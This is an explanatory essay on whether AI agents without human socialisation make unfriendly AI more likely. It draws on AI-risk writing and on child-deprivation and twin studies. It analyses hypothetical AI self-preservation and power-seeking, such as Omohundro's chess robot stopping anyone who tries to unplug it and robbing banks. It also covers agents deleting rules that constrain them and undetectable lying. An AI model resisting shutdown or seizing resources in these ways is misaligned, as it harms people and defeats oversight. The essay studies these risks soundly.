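# AI agents without human socialisation: whether they make unfriendly AI more likely, and why the risk is hard to judge early

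## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent without human socialisation is a program that pursues goals but whose dispositions were not shaped by human company, example or judgement. Writers on AI safety have asked whether such an *unsocialised agent* would be more dangerous than a human of equal ability, and whether research that produces such agents makes a catastrophe more likely. The worry starts from the observation that most adults pass up many chances to cheat or hurt others, even when nobody would find out. A common explanation is that this restraint comes from both their inborn dispositions and the years they spent among people who taught, praised and punished them.

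In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, the mathematician David Mumford (2026) estimates that a human agent takes about twenty years to develop. At four or five, children come to understand that other people have their own beliefs and desires, which shows in how well they play together. Adult-level planning comes only in adolescence. Throughout, they learn from their mistakes and from how others respond to them. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself has a much narrower experience, consisting only of positions, moves and a score. No move in the game is unkind, so the program never gets feedback about unkindness.

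### Unfriendly AI, agents and training

An *unfriendly AI* is a highly capable AI whose goals lead it to do people serious harm, whether or not it bears them ill will. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) illustrates this with a program that controls a city's traffic. People want smooth traffic because they have places to be. If the program's goals included smooth traffic but not the reason for it, the program might start running over pedestrians to raise average speeds. It wouldn't need to hate pedestrians to do this, because nothing in its goals would count against hitting them. A human dispatcher would know not to do this without being given a rule against it.

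*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a decision criterion, a set of available actions and an environment can together produce harmful behaviour without anger or resentment. Indifference is therefore enough for harm in principle. It adds that a theoretical incentive does not show that a particular trained system will act on it, let alone succeed, so only evidence about that system can settle whether it is dangerous.

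Yudkowsky also defined the opposite term, Friendly AI, by conduct, as a system whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He explicitly did not require a copy of the human instincts for friendship. If he had, every agent without social instincts would be unfriendly by definition, and there would be no need to investigate whether such agents make unfriendly AI more likely.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly defines an *agent* as something that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever ways it believes will best achieve those goals. Engineers use the word more concretely, for a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, and a memory to carry out a task over many steps. A program that searches for flights, compares them and buys a ticket is an agent in this sense. Yudkowsky offered a way to identify a program's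 goal without making claims about its inner life, which is to look for different actions that lead from different starting points to the same result. If a machine always adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, an observer can conclude that its goal is 67 and predict that it will add 3 to 64.

*Pretraining* is the first stage in making a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly written by humans. For example, it learns that "sorry" is a likely next word after "The boy told his mother that he had broken the vase and that he was". It learns this without having broken anything or apologised to anyone. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of the science of advanced AI.

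*Reinforcement learning* is training in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. The same overview distinguishes two main forms for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on people's preferences. For example, raters might compare two answers to a customer's complaint, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one they preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. This difference matters for socialisation because a rater may mark down a rude answer, while the tests check only whether the code works.

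*Socialisation* is the process by which living among people, and being taught, rewarded and punished by them, shapes what an agent wants and what it will not do. A child who grabs a toy, sees a playmate cry and hears a parent object is being socialised. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) lists the channels of socialisation in human societies as social interaction, observation, rewards and sanctions. Its mathematical model of AI agents uses a much simpler notion. The agent faces conflicts between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. It counts which choice its environment has rewarded in each situation and adjusts its behaviour to match. The paper calls this process socialisation when the rewards reflect human judgements.

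By that standard, a model trained on raters' preferences has had some socialisation, though by the everyday standard it has had very little, because it has never lived with anyone. Brennan and colleagues also point out that a badly designed or manipulated environment can socialise an agent towards undesirable behaviour as effectively as a good one can improve it. The same is true of a child raised by thieves. "Socialised" therefore describes where an agent's dispositions came from, whether or not they are good.

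### What "without human socialisation" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different absences, and arguments in this area often slide from one to another.

One is the absence of human *social instincts*, inborn dispositions such as sympathy, shame and the wish for approval. Strictly speaking, socialisation acts on these instincts and does not include them. A scolding works on a child partly because the child already minds disapproval, so an agent without that disposition might have the same childhood and turn out differently.

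Another is the absence of *upbringing*, a history of people responding to what this particular agent did. Those responses are essential. A child who lies and loses a friend's trust learns something about lying from the consequences rather than from being told that it is wrong.

The last is the absence of *human culture*, the language, stories, laws, customs and arguments that people have accumulated. Most people take in culture and upbringing together, from the same parents and teachers, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A machine can easily have one without the other. For example, a language model can take in more writing than any person could read in a lifetime before anyone has responded to anything it produced.

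The table places five minds on these scales. One of them, the *whole brain emulation* or upload, is hypothetical. It would be a computer copy of a particular person's brain, including their memories and the effects of their upbringing.

| Mind | Human social instincts | Upbringing among people | Learning from human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adult | Yes | Yes, about twenty years | Yes |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes, in the copy | Yes, up to the moment of copying | Yes |
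| Language model after pretraining | No inborn ones; it can reproduce people's descriptions of them | No | Yes, through text |
| Language model trained further by reward | As above | A thin form if people judge its behaviour; none if a computer only checks results | Yes, through text |
| Agent trained from nothing by reward | No | No, unless people supply the reward | No |

Only the bottom row is unsocialised on every count, and only when no person supplies the reward. Game-playing programs that learn by self-play belong in this row. A human designer still chooses the score, which is a judgement of a sort, but the designer makes it once, in advance, and does not change it in response to what the agent does.

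The terms are hardest to apply to the two language-model rows. If reading about shame and punishment can shape dispositions in something like the way experiencing them does, a pretrained model is partly socialised before any rater sees it. If it cannot, the model has learned how people describe restraint without acquiring any. Mumford leans towards the second view, stressing that language models have no senses and that their training texts describe so many alternate worlds that even the phrase "real world" means little to them. The texts also record a great deal of cruelty and fraud, along with disapproval of both. Developers filter the training data to reduce harmful content, but what remains is still a sample of what people write rather than of how decent people behave.

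The emulation is also useful because it has everything in the human row, yet is software that its owner could copy, speed up or alter. If an emulation became dangerous, a lack of socialisation could not be the explanation.

### More dangerous than what?

The question "Would an unsocialised agent be more dangerous?" is incomplete without a comparison. The agent can be compared either with a human of equal ability or with the AI that developers would build instead.

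The comparison with humans is meant to show what socialisation contributes. It is hard to make fairly, because a program that plans as well as a person may also work faster than any person and exist in a thousand copies. If it did more damage than the person could, its speed and the number of copies might explain all of the difference. An emulation of a human mind is a better comparison, because it shares those advantages and differs mainly in its human origins. Yudkowsky used it this way, requiring that the risk of a Friendly AI going wrong be smaller than the risk of an uploaded human going wrong, whether through inherent bad character or a botched attempt at self-improvement. He thought a designed mind could meet that requirement.

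The comparison with other AI is the one that matters for deciding what research to do, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a line of research raises by *d* the probability that the first highly capable AI is an unsocialised agent. Let *u* be the probability that such an agent does people serious harm, and *a* the same probability for the AI that it displaces. If the research changes nothing else, it alters the total risk by

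*d* × (*u* − *a*).

With invented figures of 10 per cent for *d*, 30 per cent for *u* and 20 per cent for *a*, the research adds one percentage point of risk. If *a* is 40 per cent instead, the same research removes one percentage point. The expression does not include the risk from a human of equal ability, so research on an unsocialised agent far more dangerous than a person could still make the world slightly safer, if the realistic alternative were worse. An agent no more dangerous than a person could also be a bad thing to build, if the alternative were safer than people are.

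Yudkowsky's criteria also include a version of this comparison. For an AI that is not knowably friendlier than an upload, he asked whether the risk avoided by waiting for a better design was small compared with the other dangers of the time, including biological warfare, military nanotechnology and someone else creating unfriendly AI.

### Where the question was put

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. He spent much of it warning against assuming that an AI will have human traits. The traits he discussed at greatest length were unpleasant ones, the urge to retaliate and the habit of putting oneself first, and he ascribed both to evolution. An AI without human instincts would lack these traits as well as sympathy and shame. He thought that once a system had the right underlying structure, teaching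 it friendliness would be much like teaching it anything else.

Ten years later Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on the community blog LessWrong, began emailing researchers questions about AI risk. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), an index to the results, dates the series to 2011–2013 and reproduces the wording of his email. Kruel told recipients that he wanted to estimate how aware academics were of risks from AI and how they perceived them. He said that he was not a journalist and held no formal academic position, and he asked permission to publish the answers. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people by name, including the AI researchers Nils Nilsson, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Others declined or did not want their replies published.

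The final version of the questionnaire had six questions:

- By what year would the respondent give a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming?
- How much harder would it then be to build an AI substantially better than humans at those things?
- Would AI ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research?
- How probable is it that an AI with professional human-level competence could modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours, within days or within five years?
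- How important is it to study the risks of such self-modifying AI before trying to build it?
- How probable is human extinction within 100 years as a result of self-modifying AI that nobody has proved safe?

Earlier respondents had answered a somewhat different list, with questions about "human-level machine intelligence" and extinction from "badly done AI". Kruel wrote on LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* page that he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times. The edit history of LessWrong's page on the series includes a complaint that he had taken no care to avoid wording that would make respondents disdain the topic. A later edit replaced the complaint with a note that the community had been free to suggest improvements. Because the questions changed and the respondents selected themselves, the series cannot serve as a poll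 of the field, but it is valuable as a record of the reasons some respondents gave.

Neither list included a question about instincts, upbringing or culture. One respondent, Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, raised the topic of socialisation. He named its absence among the conditions that would together make human extinction likely.

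## The argument for greater danger, premise by premise

A lack of socialisation cannot make an agent dangerous by itself. A thermostat has had no upbringing either, and nobody fears it. The case for danger needs further claims about what the agent wants, what it can do and what stands in its way. In full, the argument runs:

1. Human restraint towards others depends on social development.
2. The agent has had no social development, and nothing else in it does the same work.
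3. A capable agent that has long-term goals and lacks such restraint harms people when that serves its goals.
4. No outside check, such as equals, law or dependence on people, holds the agent back.

Therefore the agent is more dangerous than a human of equal ability.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if harming people would sometimes serve the agent's goals, because premise 3 covers only those cases. An agent whose only goal is to finish today's crossword may never have a reason to harm anyone. Writers on AI risk usually argue that such cases will arise because of *instrumental reasons*, which are reasons to seek something, such as resources or survival, because it helps with almost any goal. If most goals give an agent a reason to want more money, computing power or security than people would freely hand over, these cases will be common.

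### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 is a claim about people, and it would be false if people who grew up with very little company or teaching turned out as considerate as everyone else. But even if human restraint is entirely inborn, an agent built from scratch lacks human inborn dispositions as well as a human childhood, so it would still be unrestrained unless something replaced them. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) reaches a pessimistic conclusion this way, arguing that nobody can fully guard against an AI becoming psychopathic when ethical commitment is not in its DNA. If restraint is inborn, developers would need to build in something like sympathy instead of relying on upbringing.

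Premise 1 would also be in doubt if adults behaved well mainly because they might get caught. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes went back and forth on this possibility for a long time, and his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) presents it as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist draws on Byrnes's own experience. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. That works among people of similar power, but a vastly more capable AI could find lies that nobody could catch. The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues, and can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who cannot catch anyone. If the pessimist is right, part of what looks like inner restraint in people depends on the risk of getting caught. An upbringing that works on humans would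 then stop working on an agent that had escaped that risk, so upbringing and outside checks would not be separate protections.

Premise 2 includes a claim that needs defending, that nothing else in the agent substitutes for social development. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) observed that an intelligent alien from a social species might well be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things, and might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If he is right, developers cannot rely on intelligence alone to produce restraint. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does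 not show that the minds developers actually build will lack a substitute for social development.

Bostrom also described ways to predict what a very intelligent agent would want, and two of them show how premise 2 could fail. Competent designers could give the agent the goals they intended, or the agent could inherit its motives from a human template, as a whole brain emulation would. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes allows another exception for AI that gets its abilities by imitating people. An agent that had no upbringing but reliably passed up chances to gain by hurting people, even when it had no reason to think anyone was watching, would refute the premise.

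Any substitute for upbringing would also have to last. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper that treats AI alignment as a kind of social contract, asks why an AI would keep an inner moral sense once it was able to remove it. Bostrom's analysis provides part of an answer. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to protect them from change. It would therefore have reason to keep not hurting people as a goal if that were one of its final goals, but reason to delete it if it were only a rule that got in the way of its other goals. *Against Coercion* objects that pessimists tacitly treat human-friendly rules as arbitrary constraints, when an agent might hold them as values of its own.

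A chess robot imagined by Omohundro (2013) in *Rational agents have universal drives* illustrates premise 3. Its only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It cannot win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop, permanently if necessary, anyone who keeps trying to unplug it. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. As with the traffic program that ran over pedestrians, the robot's goal gives it no reason to avoid causing harm. Omohundro compared the robot to a human sociopath with a fixation on chess.

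Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a good objection to the claim that capable agents in general will seize power, but it is weaker against premise 3, which covers only agents that lack such values. If real AI systems turn out to have these values, premise 2 fails rather than premise 3.

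Refuting premise 3 itself would require showing that hurting people seldom benefits even an agent without scruples. People might be more useful to it as partners than as victims. Thorstad reports an argument of this kind by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Premise 3 also covers harms as small as cheating a supplier, whereas an argument about the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment needs an agent that would do far greater harm.

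Premise 4 is about the agent's surroundings. Omohundro cites estimates that sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population, 20 per cent of prisoners and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. On these figures, a sociopath is about six times as likely as anyone else to be in prison. Omohundro still thought that laws and their enforcement usually keep sociopaths from causing harm, and he wanted similar institutions for machines, alongside cooperative goals. Premise 4 would be false if such institutions worked on capable agents, or if many agents of similar ability restrained one another. It would also be false if the agent needed people to keep it running, but only until it found a way to do without them.

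Outside checks also affect whether an agent tries to gain power. The formal results in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* are most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with that much power. They may be of little use in a world of many comparable powers, where even the strongest cannot expect to gain so much and trying is risky. Weak checks therefore give an agent more reason to attempt harm, as well as a better chance of succeeding.

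A human of equal ability also faces law and rivals. If the agent is more dangerous than that human, as the argument concludes, then either these checks are weaker for the agent or the whole difference comes from the restraint it lacks.

### From dangerous agents to dangerous research

Someone could accept the whole argument and still deny that research producing unsocialised agents makes unfriendly AI more likely. That conclusion needs three more assumptions. The first is that the research leads to highly capable systems, though a program that masters a board game may contribute nothing to them. The second is that the research changes what people eventually build. But *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that agents able to carry out complex plans on their own can substitute for human labour and so have enormous potential value. If that value would draw developers to such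 agents anyway, abandoning one project might only delay them. The third is that the AI that the new agents displace would have been less dangerous.

The earlier formula, *d* × (*u* − *a*), covers that last assumption but leaves out the possibility that research makes unsocialised agents safer. Suppose that such an agent already had a probability *p* of coming first, and that the research lowers *u*, its probability of doing serious harm, by an amount *e* as well as raising *p* by *d*. The total risk then changes by

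*d* × (*u* − *a*) − (*p* + *d*) × *e*.

With the first set of invented figures used earlier, in which *d* was 10 per cent, the first part adds one percentage point of risk. If *p* is 40 per cent and *e* is two percentage points, the second part removes one percentage point, so the research doesn't change the overall risk. A small gain in safety can therefore cancel the added risk if unsocialised agents were already fairly likely to come first.

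Demski had a related reason for not pausing capability research. When Kruel asked whether it was important to solve safety before intelligence, Demski answered that he didn't think it was possible. Designing a safe intelligent system includes designing an intelligent system, so it must draw on what researchers have learned about building them.

### Demski's five conditions

Kruel had also asked for the probability of human extinction given "badly done AI", meaning a self-modifying AI that nobody has proved safe. Demski pointed out in 2012 that programs fitting this description already existed and had done little damage, so he assumed Kruel meant one with roughly human-level ability. He then named five conditions that together would make extinction very likely but not certain.

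| Condition | Probability | Demski's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: the AI has long-term goals or forms them | .1 | "Somewhat low"; he gave no separate reason |
| Not socialised | .1 | "Somewhat low"; a self-modifying system will tend to respond when people punish sociopathic behaviour, if its design allows its goals to change |
| Able to get spare computing power on the internet | .9 | "Fairly high"; he explained why this matters but not why it is likely |
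| Has a goal that is very bad for humans | .5 | Difficult to estimate, because it depends on how intelligent the agent is; many goals are achievable through cooperation |
| Alone, with no equally capable peers | .1 | "Somewhat low"; software is easy to copy, and an AI that takes as long to train as a person may have many peers by the time it is mature |

Computing power is on the list because Demski thought a human-level agent would be very unlikely to cause extinction, even if that were its explicit goal. He also thought such an agent would almost never become massively superhuman through self-modification alone, even in five years. If it could copy itself or gain more processing power, he put the chance of its becoming massively superhuman at 1 per cent within hours, 5 per cent within days and 90 per cent within five years.

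Multiplying the five probabilities gives

.1 × .1 × .9 × .5 × .1 = .00045,

or about 1 in 2,200. Demski considered this the most plausible scenario but a fairly narrow one, and he rounded the total up to .001 to allow for others. The first published version contained a stray extra factor of .1, which made the answer ten times smaller until a reader noticed.

The answer depends mostly on the three values of .1. The altered values in the next table are illustrations and not anyone's estimates.

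| Values used | Product |
|---|---|
| Demski's own | .00045 |
| "Not socialised" raised to .9 | .00405 |
| "Autonomous" raised to .9 as well | about .036 |
| "Alone" raised to .9 as well | about .33 |
| Demski's own, but with all three values of .1 changed to .3 | about .012 |

Each change from .1 to .9 multiplies the product by nine, while certainty that the agent would have a very bad goal would only double it. The bottom row matters because Demski translated the words "somewhat low" into .1. Someone who took the same words to mean .3 would get an answer 27 times as high without disagreeing with his verbal judgement.

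There is a case for raising these estimates at least a little. Developers now deliberately build systems that carry out plans on their own, so .1 for autonomy looks low, although a system can complete a task with many steps without having long-term goals. One reader of the interview could not see why Demski had put "not socialised" at only .1 when his account of socialisation required so much of the machine.

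The .00045 figure is the wrong one for deciding whether to build unsocialised agents, because it treats autonomy and lack of socialisation as uncertain. Once a project has produced an agent with both properties, Demski's other three factors give .9 × .5 × .1 = .045, or about 1 in 22, which is a hundred times the original product.

Each factor in the product should also be the probability of that condition *given that the earlier ones hold*. The plain probability will do only if the conditions are independent. Demski said that he was multiplying naively, and his comments show that the conditions are not independent. He noted that having many peers bears on whether an AI is socialised. If an AI that grows up alone is less likely to be socialised, "alone" and "not socialised" will tend to occur together. If half of all solitary agents are unsocialised, instead of a tenth, the product rises fivefold,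 to .00225. Demski also expected social pressure to work against the behaviour that bad goals cause, so those goals are more likely to persist in an unsocialised agent. Other links could lower the product, for example if developers took more care over the upbringing of an agent that they knew had long-term goals, but the links Demski mentioned raise it.

Yudkowsky criticised this style of estimate in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He wrote that people neglect conditional probabilities and often overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can drive the estimate for anything towards zero. Demski did allow for other routes, but his rounding gave them only .00055 in total, and the route in which the agent is not alone could exceed that by itself. For that route, he replaced the condition about the agent's goal with the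 condition that most such systems have goals that are bad for humans. With an invented probability of .1 for that condition, the route contributes .1 × .1 × .9 × .1 × .9 = .00081.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was wrong to call the method a fallacy. One quoted a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting competition, who recalled that its top forecasters used it all the time. Breaking a question into stages shows what an estimate depends on, as it does here, but errors come from how people choose the stages and assign numbers to them.

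Demski had doubts about his own choice of stages. He admitted that he had listed factors that might plausibly reduce the risk and multiplied them together, so each one lowered his estimate. He wondered whether he had found so many because he was looking for them. His earlier estimates had been significantly higher, even though he had tried harder then to show that AI was not so risky. He also had an interest in the answer, since he was working on AI and described himself as biased about its funding. He offered the low figure as an argument that extinction was improbable, not that it was impossible, and he thought research into safe AI could use a bit more money.

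## How much of human restraint comes from upbringing

The argument's first premise is that human restraint depends on social development. The cleanest way to test this would be to raise one group of children without human company and compare them with everyone else. That would be unethical, and an infant without a caregiver would die. The nearest substitute comes from Romania, where state institutions kept abandoned babies alive but gave them very little individual care.

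### Children from Romanian institutions

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised controlled trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. Random assignment matters because families who choose a child from an orphanage may pick a healthy, friendly one who would have done well anyway. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines almost twenty years of its results.

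The researchers screened 187 children aged between 6 and 31 months in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew slips from a hat to assign 68 children to foster care and 68 to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had hardly any foster families at the time, so the researchers recruited 56 and arranged regular support from social workers.

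The analysis groups the children by their original assignment, wherever they lived later. By age 18, all but 13 of the usual-care group had also moved into families, and more than half of the foster group had left their first foster family. For most children, the trial therefore compares family care from about age two with later family care. It can't show the effect of having no upbringing, and it probably understates the benefit of a stable family.

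The table gives the average difference between the groups, in standard deviations, from age 30 months to 16–18 years. The standard deviation measures how widely the children's scores spread. In the last five rows, a negative number means the foster care group had fewer symptoms.

| Outcome | Foster care compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| IQ | +0.39 |
| Physical growth | +0.28 |
| Failure to seek or accept comfort (reactive attachment disorder) | −0.61 |
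| Overfamiliarity with strangers (disinhibited social engagement) | −0.35 |
| Anxiety, low mood and similar problems | −0.22 |
| Aggression, defiance and similar problems | −0.15, not statistically significant |
| Inattention and hyperactivity | −0.05, not statistically significant |

Foster care had a weak overall effect on aggression and defiance, the problems most relevant to restraint. It made almost no difference in early childhood but a medium-sized one in adolescence. Part of any such difference could come from who did the rating, since foster parents may describe their children more favourably than other caregivers do.

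*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) examined *callous-unemotional traits*, which include reduced guilt, little empathy and limited concern for others. These traits are closer to a lack of inner restraint than aggression is, because a child who hits someone in anger may still feel terrible about it. The researchers assessed 95 of the trial's children at age twelve, and 50 children who had never lived in an institution. The children who had lived in institutions were more callous on average. Among boys, those assigned to foster care were less callous than those assigned to usual care.

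Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023) note in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review of 22 studies, that the foster and usual-care groups did not differ significantly in their average callousness scores when boys and girls were combined. But the usual-care children were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for high callousness. Foster care may have prevented extreme cases without changing the typical child. However, few of the 95 children can have scored that high, so a handful of them could have produced the ratio.

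Humphreys and colleagues also found that caregivers' responsiveness to distress statistically accounted for some of the benefit of foster care for boys, while caregivers' warmth did not. Nobody assigned caregivers to be more or less responsive, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups. If the finding is right, the boys benefited from having someone respond when they were upset, which is only possible with a child who gets upset and can be comforted.

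The newest results concern social skill more than goodwill. Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, reports on 93 participants at an average age of nearly 19. In everyday skills such as communication and getting on with others, those assigned to foster care functioned like typical 15-year-olds, and the usual-care group like 12-year-olds. Both groups were well behind people who had never lived in an institution. Someone with a 12-year-old's social skills may often offend people without wishing them harm.

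The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children for longer but did not assign them at random. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) compared 165 children adopted from Romania by British families with 52 children adopted within Britain. The fall of the Ceaușescu regime largely determined the Romanian children's age at adoption, which makes it less likely that families left the most difficult children in institutions longest.

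Children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees on most measures. Those who had spent longer there had more autism-like symptoms, inattention and overfamiliarity with strangers, and these problems lasted into their twenties. At ages 22 to 25, parents reported more dishonesty, fighting and defiance in the long-deprived group than in the British group, but the adoptees' own reports showed no difference. About a fifth of the long-deprived group had none of the problems the researchers tracked at any age.

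A callous person may still behave acceptably. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous-unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, examined the same study's participants at 15. Parents' ratings placed 22 of them in the highly callous group, defined as roughly the top fifth of scorers, and 19 of those 22 did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent serious misbehaviour. The researchers suggested that supportive adoptive families might have kept callousness from turning into bad behaviour. If so, the adoptees' good conduct depended partly on their surroundings and might not have lasted in worse ones.

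Later help may repair some of the damage. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, found that adoptees who received psychological therapy or special educational support by age 11 later improved more in attention, autism-like symptoms and behaviour with strangers. They found no such link with a measure of adult mental health that included conduct disorder and defiance. The children who got help were not chosen at random, so the help may not have caused the improvements.

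### What twins and adopted children add

In twin and adoption studies, genes account for about half of the variation in antisocial behaviour and the environment that siblings share accounts for about a fifth, according to *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage as independent predictors*. The remaining 30 per cent or so comes from experiences siblings don't share and from measurement error.

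Researchers get these shares from how alike twins are. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If *I* is the correlation between identical twins and *F* the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest version of the calculation is:

- genes: 2 × (*I* − *F*)
- shared home: 2*F* − *I*
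- everything else: 1 − *I*

For example, correlations of .70 for identical twins and .45 for fraternal twins would attribute 50 per cent of the variation in a trait to genes, 20 per cent to the shared home and 30 per cent to everything else. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar experiences than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Adoption studies avoid that assumption by comparing children with their biological and adoptive relatives.

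These percentages describe differences between people, so they don't mean that half of any one person's honesty is genetic. They also leave out the effect of anything that everyone in the sample has in common. In an English village, for example, hearing English would explain almost none of the differences in how well children speak it, because they all hear it, but without hearing it none of them would speak it. Similarly, almost all the twins in these studies had someone to look after them. Upbringing could therefore be indispensable even if the shared-home figure is 20 per cent.

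The genetic share has the same limitation, because it measures the effects of genetic differences between people and leaves out the effects of what all humans inherit. If sympathy is part of the normal human inheritance, most of its contribution to restraint won't appear in the figure. Twin studies therefore can't show how an agent would behave without the common inheritance or the common upbringing.

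The shared-home figure also leaves out part of socialisation. If a friend, teacher or parent treats two siblings differently, the effects of that difference fall under "everything else". The genetic share can also include effects that pass through other people. If a child's irritable temperament leads adults to punish the child more harshly, and the punishment makes the child more aggressive, the calculation may count the whole effect as genetic.

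The shares also vary with age, sex and the type of behaviour. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* reports that Rhee and Waldman's meta-analysis found genes explained more of the variation in childhood than in adolescence or adulthood. *Etiology of Pervasive Versus Situational Antisocial Behaviors* found that, in preadolescents who misbehaved across different settings, genes accounted for most of the variation among boys, while the shared home accounted for most of it among girls.

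Callousness looks more heritable than antisocial behaviour in general. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* cites a heritability estimate of 67 per cent for callous-unemotional traits at age seven, and reports that studies of adolescents and adults find little or no effect of the shared home on psychopathic traits. In the Bucharest trial, however, moving boys from orphanages to foster families made them less callous. The findings probably differ because the twins' homes were much more alike than an orphanage and a foster family are. Ordinary differences between homes may have little effect on callousness even if extreme neglect has a considerable effect.

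### Good homes and early brain damage

A good upbringing is not always enough to produce restraint. In 1999 Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had grown up in stable homes but had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, early in life. According to the summary in *The role of medial prefrontal cortex in early social cognition*, the patients had normal basic cognitive abilities, but they stole and were violent towards people and property. They also reasoned about moral dilemmas at a level far below their age, mostly from an egocentric point of view.

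People who suffer similar damage as adults also tend to ignore the future consequences of their actions, and their bodies also respond abnormally to the prospect of punishment. But the early damage impaired moral reasoning much more. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests this may be because people injured later can draw on experience gained while the region still worked. On that account, a healthy prefrontal cortex helps a child learn from other people, and some of that learning survives later damage to the region.

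Two cases can't establish how often this happens, especially since doctors are more likely to write up a patient who steals than one who had the same injury and grew up without trouble. However, *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two further studies with similar results, in which earlier injuries led to milder cognitive problems but more severe social and moral ones. A stable home did not make up for the ability the two patients lacked, but it is unclear what that ability was. They may have had too little concern for others, or they may have been unable to learn from punishment of any kind.

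### Psychopathy after an ordinary childhood

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness with traits such as grandiosity, impulsiveness and delinquency. *A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* (de Ruiter, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) combined 47 studies of 12,737 people and found moderate links between psychopathy and physical abuse, emotional abuse and neglect. Links of that size leave room for many psychopathic people who were never mistreated, as well as many mistreated people who are not psychopathic. Psychopathy would be strong evidence that restraint depends on upbringing if it only ever followed a bad childhood.

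Mistreatment may also be less closely linked to callousness than to the other traits of psychopathy. *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences* studied 1,842 adult twins and found that those who remembered worse parenting were more manipulative, erratic and antisocial, but not more callous. Neglect may be an exception. *Addressing the Complex Links between Psychopathy and Childhood Maltreatment*, a study of 846 adults, linked neglect to the "meanness" side of psychopathy and abuse to poor self-control. Both studies relied on adults' own accounts of their childhoods, which their current personalities may affect.

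Pasalich and colleagues describe research that distinguishes two variants of callousness. People with the *primary* variant inherited weak emotional responses, while people with the *secondary* variant have stronger emotions but learned to suppress them after abuse, neglect or violence. The secondary variant supports the first premise, because a bad upbringing has damaged a capacity the person already had. The primary variant shows how far an ordinary upbringing can fail when a child's emotional responses are weak.

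### How far the first premise holds

Human restraint depends on upbringing, but less than the premise suggests. A child needs some care just to survive, and the Romanian evidence indicates that severe neglect in the first years makes callousness more likely. But many children who were neglected in this way did not become callous, and most of the adoptees who did become callous did not develop conduct disorder. The adoptees also had other people around them, first in the institutions and then in families, so researchers can't say how much restraint a person with no socialisation at all would have.

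Upbringing alone is not sufficient. Anderson's two patients grew up in stable homes but did not develop normal moral reasoning, and people with the primary variant of callousness can come from ordinary families. The evidence best supports the view that upbringing works by acting on inborn capacities, such as distress, sympathy and sensitivity to disapproval. The first premise would be more accurate if it were that human restraint depends on social development acting on human social instincts.

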